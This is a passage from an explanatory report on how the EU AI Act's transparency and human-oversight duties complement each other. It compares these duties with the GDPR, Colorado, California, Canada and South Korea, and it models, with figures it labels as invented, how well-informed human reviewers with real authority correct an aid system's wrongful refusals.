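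The difference between the two articles also shows in their wording. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) examined what each requirement in Articles 8 to 15 is about. They split the text at every numbered item, and again wherever an item contained more than one "shall", "must" or "may", which gave 111 statements. They then removed those that impose no duty of their own on providers or deployers, such as permissions and tasks for the Commission, which left 87.

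Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements by whether they directly address a risk specific to AI, require a process, or require a document. The raters first practised on 21 requirements and refined the category definitions until they agreed well enough. In the full exercise, they stated their confidence in each label, and a high-confidence label counted about three times as much as a low-confidence one. Each requirement went into the category with the highest total.

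Article 13 contains 16 requirements, of which 2 address AI-specific risks and 14 require documentation. Article 14 contains 12, of which 8 address AI-specific risks and 4 require a process. These counts are based on the original text of the Act, but they still hold because the July 2026 amendment left both articles unchanged.

Article 13 mostly specifies what the provider must write in the instructions. Article 14 deals more directly with what can go wrong when people supervise AI, such as automation bias or the lack of any means to intervene. A provider could therefore meet most of Article 13 by writing good instructions, whereas Article 14 requires changes to the product.

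The count does not show that transparency matters less for AI risks. The raters classified each requirement by what it demands, which can differ from its purpose. For example, they classified none of the 18 requirements in Article 9 as AI-specific, although that article obliges providers to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The count also gives every item equal weight, including the provider's contact details and the system's accuracy.

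The classification is somewhat uncertain. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the four raters scored 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for the AI-specific category, and one pair scored 0.46. All four work at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues recommend repeating the classification with raters who have legal expertise. A few requirements could change category, but probably not enough to reverse a contrast of 2 out of 16 against 8 out of 12.

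Schnitzer and colleagues also listed 40 sources of AI risk and traced each to the provisions that address it. Only one, output that people cannot interpret, appears under both Article 13 and Article 14. The overlap is larger than this suggests. For instance, they traced overseers' insufficient understanding of a system to Article 14 alone, but most of the facts that would help overseers understand it are in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

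### One planned standard becomes three

European standards writers first covered the two duties in one draft and then separated them. A project record from ISS (2025), the Serbian standards institute, describes a Part 1 that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The plan had not changed by February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. In January, the working group had dealt with the last objections to the combined draft and sent it to the Commission, the final step before public comment.

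The combined draft never reached that stage. On 11 March 2026, the Serbian institute registered a new CEN/CENELEC project called "Transparency and human oversight" as Part 3, so the drafters apparently planned for a time to keep the two duties together and separate only logging. By late May they had split the two duties as well. The logging draft went out for comment on 28 May, and the German project for a CEN/CENELEC standard on human oversight alone began the next day. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three parts.

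None of these records gives a reason for the split, and ETUC notes that ongoing standardisation projects are confidential.

The changes make older guidance confusing. AESIA's oversight guide still uses prEN 18229-1, the combined draft's number, which now refers only to logging. In 2025, prEN 18229-2 was the number of a CEN/CENELEC project on accuracy and robustness, but it is now used for transparency.

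The overlap remains after the split. The CEN/CENELEC draft on human oversight has its own clauses on helping overseers interpret output, training material for overseers, and the instructions for use. The logging draft also has a clause on the instructions for use, and another on events that help the deployer monitor the system. A provider that follows all three parts will have to combine their requirements in one set of instructions.

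The parts may also take effect at different times, so a provider could have a presumption of conformity for its stop button while still having to show by other means that its accuracy figures are sufficient. Whether the presumption covers help with interpreting output, which both articles require, will depend on an annex to each standard that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

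## How other laws pair disclosure with human review

The family whose aid application was rejected needed to reach someone with authority over the decision. The AI Act gave them no right to do so, but EU data protection law sometimes does. EU data protection law is one of several laws outside the AI Act that combine disclosure with human review, though they differ in who receives the information and when a person intervenes.

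### A right to a human under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a high-risk AI system, the controller is usually the deployer. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

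An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so the safeguards for a family refused by AESIA's aid system would depend on the statute that authorises the system.

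The disclosure duties cover the same decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people that it uses automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies to data collected from the person and Article 14 to data from elsewhere. People can also request this information under Article 15. A fully automated decision with serious effects triggers both the disclosure duty and the human review duty, so neither duty has to trigger the other.

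Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a recruiter looks at a score, reads the CV and decides for herself, the applicant has no right to human intervention under Article 22 and no guaranteed right to learn the logic of the score. This gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even one who contributes little. The AI Act does not create the same incentive, because adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification.

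The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) greatly narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit. The difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision when the lender makes the final choice.

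In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not.

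The ruling does not define "strongly", and it concerned a score that one company passed to another. But similar reasoning could apply to a supermarket chain whose recruiters accept the CV ranker's results in nearly every case. Logs that show automation bias might also be evidence that the decisions were in effect automated, which would give rejected applicants rights that the chain thought did not apply.

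### What an explanation is for

The second ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

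In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a court-appointed expert wanted the credit agency to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU took a different approach. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex.

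The judges added that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. AESIA favours this kind of counterfactual explanation.

According to the judgment, the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest a decision, because those rights cannot fully protect somebody who does not understand the reasons for the decision. Disclosure under the GDPR therefore partly serves to make human review work, although a person can ask for the information without asking for a review.

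Dun & Bradstreet had objected to disclosure on the grounds of trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that raises this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did.

The GDPR is less precise about the person who intervenes. Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must know or how they should review the decision. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. But a controller could give the customer a good explanation and give its own reviewer only the score.

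In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act. The new wording would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The paragraph that grants the right to human intervention would stay the same.

### Colorado's informed reviewer

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation.

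The new law drops risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The remaining requirements are mostly disclosure and human review.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as employment, education, housing, lending and public benefits. Ranking or scoring people can be enough, so the law would cover the supermarket chain's CV ranker even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The duties follow in sequence:

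1. The developer gives the deployer the system's known limitations and risks, the categories of training data, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review.
2. Before using the system, the deployer notifies applicants. A prominent public notice close to the application form would do.
3. If the chain rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and to explain her rights.
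4. She may then ask how to correct wrong data, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

Here the rejection triggers both the fuller disclosure and her right to a review, and the disclosure includes notice of that right.

For human review to count as meaningful under the law, the reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors. Without this information, her review does not legally count as meaningful, even if she has full authority over the decision.

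The AI Act has similar requirements, spread across Articles 13, 14 and 26. Colorado's wording is stricter on automation bias, because a reviewer who knows about the bias but still accepts every score has not complied. It is weaker on accuracy, since "material limitations" might include an error rate, but a developer could argue that a general remark about career breaks is enough.

The duty to offer a review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A chain that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that it cannot reread every CV on request. If it refuses a review, the applicant cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

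The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require the notice sent after a rejection to give specific reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment," rather than refer to internal policies. The notice would also have to describe what any human reviewer did. The draft also recommends that developers provide instructions for finding the main factors behind an individual output, which a reviewer would need.

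The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after publication. The department had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law.

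### California lets good oversight replace disclosure

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but they apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

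If nobody meets that test, the business must notify people before it uses the system. The notice must explain, among other things, which categories of personal information affect the output and what role a human plays. The business must also either let people opt out in favour of another process or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Under these rules, a company with a competent reviewer owes applicants none of this. California therefore treats oversight during the decision partly as a substitute for disclosure to the applicant. This rewards companies for employing proper reviewers, since having someone click "approve" doesn't meet the test. But the applicant may never learn that a system scored her, so she would struggle to notice if the company has wrongly judged its reviewer competent.

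### Canada and South Korea: oversight built into use

Canadian federal departments have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2020. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which determines the system's level from I to IV. Level I decisions have minor, brief effects that are easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions can have very serious and irreversible effects.

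At Levels I and II, the system may decide by itself. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. A general explanation of common results is enough at Level I, but people who are refused something at the higher levels must receive an explanation of their own case. Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision.

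The impact level thus sets both duties, and an official gets involved without the affected person having to ask. If AESIA's aid system were rated Level III, it could not refuse a family without an official's decision. This approach saves officials' time for the decisions that matter most, but the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and an overly optimistic answer can lower both safeguards.

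South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the AI Act. Its category of high-impact AI includes systems for hiring, loan screening and medical devices. Under Article 31, businesses must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on such AI. Under Article 34, they must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. They must also have a plan for explaining its results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible.

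Both duties apply to high-impact systems whether or not anyone complains. The "user" who gets the notice may be the company that bought the hiring tool rather than the applicant. Korea's Personal Information Protection Act is more useful to applicants. Since March 2024, it has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse one that significantly affects their rights or duties. Like the EU, Korea has put supervision in its AI law and individual requests in its data protection law.

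### Before the decision or after a complaint

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets governments decide how to combine disclosure with human review. Article 8 requires each state to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. Article 14 adds that affected people should, where appropriate, receive enough information to contest a decision. The treaty's explanatory report mentions human review before and after a decision as possible safeguards. The treaty binds states that ratify it, and enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

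| Law | Who is told what | Who can intervene | What triggers the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Affected person: the logic and consequences of the decision | Someone at the controller, on request | A fully automated decision triggers both |
| Colorado | Deployer: limits and instructions. Affected person: use of the system, then its role in a rejection | A trained and informed reviewer, on request | A rejection triggers the fuller disclosure and the right to review |
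| California | Affected person: how the system works and how to opt out | A person in the alternative process or on appeal | The absence of competent human involvement triggers both |
| Canada | Affected person: an explanation that grows with the impact level | An official who makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | The impact level sets both |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | User: that the product relies on high-impact AI | People whom the business assigns to supervise the system | High-impact status triggers both |
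| Council of Europe convention | Authorities and, where appropriate, affected persons: enough to contest a decision | Left to each state | Left to each state |

The timing of the review has large practical effects. Suppose an administration makes 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong. If one refused family in ten asks for a review, and the reviewer recognises every mistake, she will correct about 10 of the 100. Better letters might persuade three in ten of the wrongly refused families to ask, and then she would correct 30. An official who checked every refusal before it was issued could in principle correct all 100, but she would have to read 1,000 files.

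Review on request is cheaper, and it brings in facts that only the family knows. But it misses people who are too ill, busy or discouraged to ask. It also rarely reveals errors in people's favour, because few families contest an award they should not have received. It is useless for an insulin pump, because a dose cannot be undone.

The two approaches also differ in who receives information. Under the AI Act, it goes mainly to the deployer and the overseer, although the Act also includes a right to an explanation. The GDPR requires information for the affected person and leaves what the reviewer needs to know largely to guidelines. Colorado's law requires information for both, but it doesn't require supervision while the system is in use.

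### Disclosure without review

Some laws require disclosure but not human review. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The act does not entitle her to have a human review the application.

When Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate committee said it expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, that applicants would learn what to improve, and that applicants refused because of wrong information could have it corrected. On this view, disclosure can prevent some errors and expose others without a formal right to review. That is plausible for a wrong address or a debt already repaid, but less convincing when all the data are correct and the model has given them too much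 weight, because the applicant then has nothing to correct.

Colorado's law partly fills this gap. A lender can use the federal notice in place of the state one if its content is sufficient, but this exception covers only notices and disclosures, so a refused borrower can still request a human review.

The state chose disclosure alone for most health care. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They do not have to explain individual decisions or offer a review, except in employment and, under separate rules, financial assistance. Legislators gave no reason in the law, but the section's heading, "Compliance with other legal obligations", suggests that they wanted to avoid duplicating existing health rules. They exempted medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration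 from both the disclosure and review duties, so a Denver patient with an insulin pump would have to rely on device regulation for either protection.

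## The argument that each safeguard needs the other

Colorado's patients get disclosure without a right to review. How much they lose by this depends on whether information helps when nobody has to act on it. EU regulators combine transparency and human oversight because they think each is weak alone, but they don't give their reasons in one place.

### Four premises

Many of the reasons are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the AI Act's preamble. Two older texts also influenced the debate. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, list human oversight and transparency among seven requirements for AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) sets out five principles for governments and companies.

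Together with AESIA's oversight guide, these texts support an argument with four premises:

1. **Some risks survive design.** *Recital 66* (European Commission) calls the requirements for high-risk systems "necessary to effectively mitigate the risks", which is less than eliminating them. Article 14(2) aims human oversight particularly at the risks that persist. The OECD also wants people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.
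2. **A person can catch some of the remaining errors while the system is in use.** Recital 73, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expects overseers to intervene to avoid harm, or to stop a system that does not perform as intended. The 2019 guidelines also call for people to take part in decisions or monitor them.
3. **She can do so only if she is informed.** AESIA reasons that nobody can monitor a system without understanding how it works, and that nobody can understand it unless it is transparent.
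4. **Information prevents harm only if someone can act on it.** *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies transparency by what deployers can do with it, such as choosing a suitable system, using it correctly and fulfilling their obligations. One of those obligations is to assign human oversight. The OECD wants people harmed by an output to have information that lets them challenge it.

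If all four premises are true, the overseer needs information, and that information helps only if somebody has the power to use it. The texts support the third premise better than the fourth, because AESIA repeatedly states the third outright, while the fourth has to be inferred from the purposes the texts give for transparency.

The OECD calls all five of its principles, from sustainable growth to accountability, "complementary" and wants readers to consider them as a whole. It does not explain how any one of them depends on another.

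### Complements, substitutes and independent layers

Two safeguards are complementary if each prevents more harm when the other is in place than it would alone. Let C(t, o) be the number of errors that overseers correct, where t is 1 if they have good information and 0 if not, and o is 1 if they have full authority and 0 if not. The safeguards are complementary if

C(1, 1) − C(0, 1) > C(1, 0) − C(0, 0).

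The left side is the gain from better information when overseers have full authority, and the right side is the gain when they don't.

Two safeguards are substitutes when one reduces the need for the other. AESIA describes oversight and testing this way, saying that, other things being equal, the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks and governance must be. California treats a competent reviewer as a partial substitute for a notice to the applicant.

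If two safeguards are independent, each catches the same share of the errors that reach it, whether or not the other exists. Suppose two officials check refusals of aid one after the other, and each catches half of the mistakes she sees. Out of 400 mistakes, the first catches 200 and the second catches 100 of the remaining 200. If the first is ill, the second sees all 400 and still catches half of them, or 200.

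Complementary safeguards don't provide this kind of backup. If officials aren't allowed to change any decision, they can't correct errors even with perfect information. A provider that counts transparency and oversight as two separate lines of defence in its risk assessment will therefore overestimate how safe its system is.

### Four hundred wrongful refusals

A simple model makes the argument more precise:

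errors corrected = errors × share reviewed × chance of detection × chance that the overseer can and does act

Suppose AESIA's aid system wrongly refuses 400 families a year, and an official reviews every refusal (all figures here are invented). She notices 30% of the mistakes. She reverses half of those and lacks the authority, time or confidence to reverse the rest. She therefore corrects 400 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 60 refusals a year.

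Transparency mainly raises the chance of detection. AESIA wants the officials responsible for aid to see how accurately the system predicts social exclusion and whether it gives similar families similar results. If this raises the chance of detection to 0.6, the official corrects 120 refusals. If the administration instead gives her full authority and enough time, so that she always acts on what she notices, she also corrects 120. With both improvements, she corrects 240.

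Each improvement alone therefore helps 60 more families, but both together help 180 more rather than 120. The extra 60 are families whose cases she would notice only with better information and could reverse only with more authority.

This follows from multiplying the factors, so it depends on the assumption that a correction requires both detection and action. That assumption seems safe, because an official can't deliberately correct a mistake she hasn't noticed. Improving detection adds corrections for more families when she has more authority, but the percentage increase is the same, since doubling detection doubles the corrections however much authority she has.

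In this model, it is usually better to improve the weaker factor first, unless it is much harder to change. Raising detection by ten percentage points from the starting point would help 20 more families, compared with 12 for the same increase in action.

The share of refusals reviewed matters just as much. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, Hindi (2025) quotes the algorithmic fairness researcher Ben Green as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. If the official had time to review only half the refusals, she could make at most 120 corrections instead of 240. She could hurry through all the refusals, but she would probably notice fewer mistakes per hundred files.

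### When the official overrules a correct decision

An official who can reverse wrong refusals can also reverse correct ones. Suppose the system also refuses 3,600 families who don't qualify for aid. With poor information, the official mistakes 5% of these refusals for errors, and with good information only 2%. She is as likely to act on a mistaken doubt as on a justified one.

| Information | Acts on her doubts | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Difference |
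|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Half the time | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Poor | Always | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Good | Half the time | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| Good | Always | 240 | 72 | 168 |

When the official has poor information, she creates more errors than she corrects, and giving her more authority makes this worse. When she has good information, the same increase in authority doubles the benefit. Because the quality of her information determines whether more authority helps or harms, the two safeguards are even more complementary than in the first calculation.

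A simple count treats wrong refusals and wrong awards as equally bad, which is doubtful here. A wrong refusal may leave a family without money for food, while a wrong award costs the public budget one payment. If a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong award, giving the official more authority helps even when the official has poor information. The weights could be very different for an insulin pump, since a doctor who cancels a correct dose may also harm the patient.

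Better information also has to help the official tell right decisions from wrong ones. A general warning that the system is unreliable might only make her more suspicious of all its decisions. If her detection rate rose to 60% but she also doubted 10% of the correct refusals, then with full authority she would correct 240 mistakes and make 360 new ones.

In the model, detection and action are separate, although an official who isn't allowed to change decisions will probably stop looking for mistakes. The model also leaves out the system's wrong awards, which a review of refusals can't find. Finally, it covers only one year, and the number of errors could fall in later years if the administration reports the corrections to the provider and the provider fixes the fault.

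The number of errors could also rise if an administration accepts a worse system because it expects officials to catch the mistakes. The model cannot show this effect because the number of errors is fixed at 400.

### Where the premises are weakest

Providers could use the first premise, that some risks survive design, as an excuse to stop improving their systems early and leave the rest to the overseer. The AI Act partly prevents this by requiring safer design before other measures. The premise is hard to deny for the aid system, which predicts a family's future from incomplete data and will sometimes be wrong however well its provider designs it. But accepting the premise does not commit the administration to using the system with an overseer, because it could also decide not to use the system.

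The second premise faces a more basic difficulty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a paper by researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, notes that organisations often adopt AI because they want better decisions than human experts could make. If they succeed, it is puzzling why a less accurate person should correct the system.

An overseer can be less accurate than the system on average and still improve the result, as long as she knows when to step in. Suppose the system decides 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, while an official working alone would manage only 800. She leaves most decisions alone but telephones 50 families whose files lack a document, and finds and corrects 20 wrong refusals. The administration now gets 920 cases right because she obtained facts that the system didn't have. If she had only looked at the same data again, there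 would be much less reason to expect an improvement.

The third premise is too strong, because overseers can sometimes catch errors through knowledge of their own field. For example, a doctor who knows that her patient skipped lunch may question a dose without knowing anything about the pump's software. The model allows for this by starting with a detection rate of 30% rather than zero. Green also argues that explanations may not help people oversee an algorithm.

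A weaker version is easier to defend, namely that an overseer catches more errors if she has information that helps her tell good outputs from bad ones. This is enough for the argument, since complementary safeguards only need to make each other more effective. But it means a provider can't assume that every additional disclosure improves oversight. Experiments are needed to measure how much particular kinds of information help.

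The fourth premise is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than regulators might want, because disclosure can prevent harm without an overseer. A provider that has to reveal a high error rate for families without an income record might fix the fault before disclosing it. An administration that reads about the fault might buy another system, a choice that Recital 72 mentions. Söderlund argues in her doctoral thesis that enforcement of EU technology law depends crucially on transparency directed at oversight, more than on transparency towards individuals.

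In each of these cases the provider, the buyer or an authority acts on the information, not the overseer. Oversight therefore depends on transparency more than the reverse. But the overseer is hard to replace once the system has produced a wrong result in an individual case, because someone has to notice the refusal and reverse it, and a buyer's choice or an authority's fine comes too late for that family.

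### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green made the best-known case against this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws.

The first is that, according to the evidence he reviewed, people can't do the oversight that the policies require. The second is that the policies therefore promise protection that overseers can't provide, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agencies and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm.

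The second flaw is a serious problem for the model because it means oversight can increase the number of errors. Suppose officials working without an algorithm would wrongly refuse 300 families a year. The administration would not have risked introducing an automatic system that wrongly refuses 400, but it introduces one after promising that an official will review every refusal. At the original rates, she corrects 60 of the wrongful refusals and leaves 340, which is 40 more than officials would have made without the algorithm.

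With good information and full authority, only 160 wrongful refusals would remain, and the families would be better off. Green's objection is therefore strongest where oversight is weak, and the administration may not know how weak the oversight is when it makes the decision.

Green doubts that better forms of human oversight would be enough to solve the problem. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages:

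1. The agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work.
2. The public must be able to review this justification democratically, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after approval.

Before the administration relied on its officials to catch the aid system's wrongful refusals, it would have to test whether they do. If they caught only 30% in a trial, it could not present their review as a solution.

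The AI Act includes only part of what Green proposes. It arguably requires the provider to test oversight, and the administration must cover oversight in its fundamental rights impact assessment, but neither the test nor the assessment needs public approval. Green's second stage would also be hard to apply to a supermarket chain's hiring tool, because he designed it for public bodies, which answer to voters.

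His proposal has limits even for governments. An agency that wants to use an algorithm has an incentive to produce favourable evidence, and the public may find a technical trial hard to judge. A system that passes both stages will still refuse some families wrongly, so someone has to correct those decisions. Institutional oversight is best seen as a condition for relying on individual overseers. It would also make the premises safer to rely on by testing them before the system is used.

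Later research has mostly tried to establish when human oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* accepts much of the criticism. It reports that oversight has had mixed results and that efforts to help overseers, such as training and confidence scores, have had inconsistent effects. It proposes that, for oversight to be effective, the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

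The first two conditions closely match the case for combining authority with transparency. The other two explain why the combination may not be enough. An official can know that a refusal is wrong and have the power to reverse it, but be too exhausted to concentrate or care more about meeting her manager's target for refusals.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a similar view from the legal scholar Lena Enqvist. She points out that results can vary greatly depending on who oversees which process and when, and that the design of oversight should take account of transparency and the overseer's mandate and working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for effective oversight, also cites Green's article, five years after he first published it.

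These answers are reasonable, but they hold only under certain conditions. They show that Green's evidence doesn't rule out effective oversight, but they don't show that a typical benefits office achieves it. A law that adopts the conditions without requiring anyone to check that they are met would be open to the same objection.

### Who gets the blame

Green also worries that oversight rules shift blame to frontline staff. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), M. C. Elish, a researcher on human-robot interaction, compared the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash. When the system fails, that person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

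The aid official could easily end up in this position. At the original rates, 340 wrongful refusals remain after her review. She missed 280 of them and noticed the other 60 but could not or did not change them. Her name is in the log for all 340. If a newspaper discovers the refusals, the provider can point out that its system only makes proposals, and the administration can point out that a trained official confirmed each refusal.

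The vague wording in AESIA's guide could encourage this. The introduction places final responsibility on the people at the provider and the deployer who are responsible for the system, but the discussion of automation bias places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on "the people who interact with the high-risk system". AESIA probably wants to keep overseers alert, but an employer could quote the second passage against an official who had no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

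The AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers rather than individual overseers, but it doesn't protect overseers from discipline at work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* suggests a fairer standard, since its conditions for effective oversight draw partly on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. People usually deserve blame only for things they could have known about and influenced. An official who lacks information or authority therefore can't oversee a system effectively and shouldn't be blamed when oversight fails.

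A related objection is that transparency can shift responsibility from the provider to the deployer, even though only the provider can retrain the model. Suppose the provider knows that its aid system performs badly for families without an income record. Instead of fixing the system, it adds a sentence to the instructions for use that excludes such families. When the system wrongly refuses one of them, the provider replies that it warned the administration.

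But the instructions don't release the provider from its duties on safer design and effective oversight. The written warning could even be evidence against the provider, because it proves that the provider knew about the fault. *Trust and Transparency in AI* also reports an argument that the law could treat systems that are hard to oversee effectively as defective products. If courts accepted this, a provider could not escape liability simply by assigning the problem to somebody else's staff.

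Some of this shift in responsibility is fair, but a warning should transfer responsibility only as far as the recipient can act on it. If the instructions clearly exclude families without an income record, and the administration can easily send their applications to an official instead, the administration should answer for using the system on them anyway. Holding it responsible would be unfair if those families made up half of all applicants and the provider had sold the system as suitable for everyone. It would also be unfair for the administration to pass the warning, and the responsibility, on to an official who has 300 files and no power to change the result.

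### Reasons that do not depend on catching errors

Some arguments for transparency and oversight are about how institutions should treat people, and they would hold even if reviewers never improved a decision. If the aid system never made a mistake, a refused family might still object that no person had considered its situation.

One such reason is dignity. The OECD lists dignity and autonomy among the values that AI should respect, and names human oversight as one of the safeguards for them. On this view, an institution treats a family as mere data if nobody with any power looks at its circumstances. An official who approves refusals without reading them would not satisfy this concern. Dignity therefore also requires that the official have the information to understand the case and the authority to decide otherwise.

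People disagree about how much accuracy to give up for human consideration. If it led to 20 more wrongful refusals a year, many families would probably prefer the machine. Others might accept a somewhat higher risk to have a person hear them. The argument is much easier to accept where review takes extra time but doesn't make the decisions worse.

A different reason is accountability, which means that someone should have to explain a decision and face consequences if it was improper, even when it is too late to correct it. Busuioc et al. (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, regard disclosure as necessary but not sufficient for accountable AI. A published description of the aid system lets journalists and members of parliament ask better questions, but it doesn't oblige anybody to answer them. The 2019 guidelines treat accountability as a separate requirement, with audits and a way for people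 to get redress.

AESIA gives accountability as a reason never to transfer control entirely to a machine, but that does not require the accountable person to be the official who reviews the file. The head of the administration may bear more responsibility, because she chose the system, set the caseload and decided how much authority the official would have.

The ability to contest a decision is partly a way to correct errors, but a family can value it even when the challenge fails, because the family gets to state its case and receive an answer to its arguments. For that, it needs reasons it can understand and a reviewer who could change the decision. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not guarantee the family either.

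## Evidence on whether informed overseers catch errors

The official in the model of the aid system noticed 30% of wrongful refusals with poor information and 60% with good information. Both figures were invented, but researchers have tried to measure how often people correct an AI system's mistakes, and whether they correct more of them when they know more about the system. Much of the recent work comes from medicine, where the right answer is easier to establish than in hiring or welfare.

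### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the AI Act's own examples comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

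The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how applicants would perform. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model, and a third had advice from the generic model. The last group was unusually well informed because the researchers told them that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

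Professionals advised by the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

When a system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They often overruled the advice, but partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not remove the bias.

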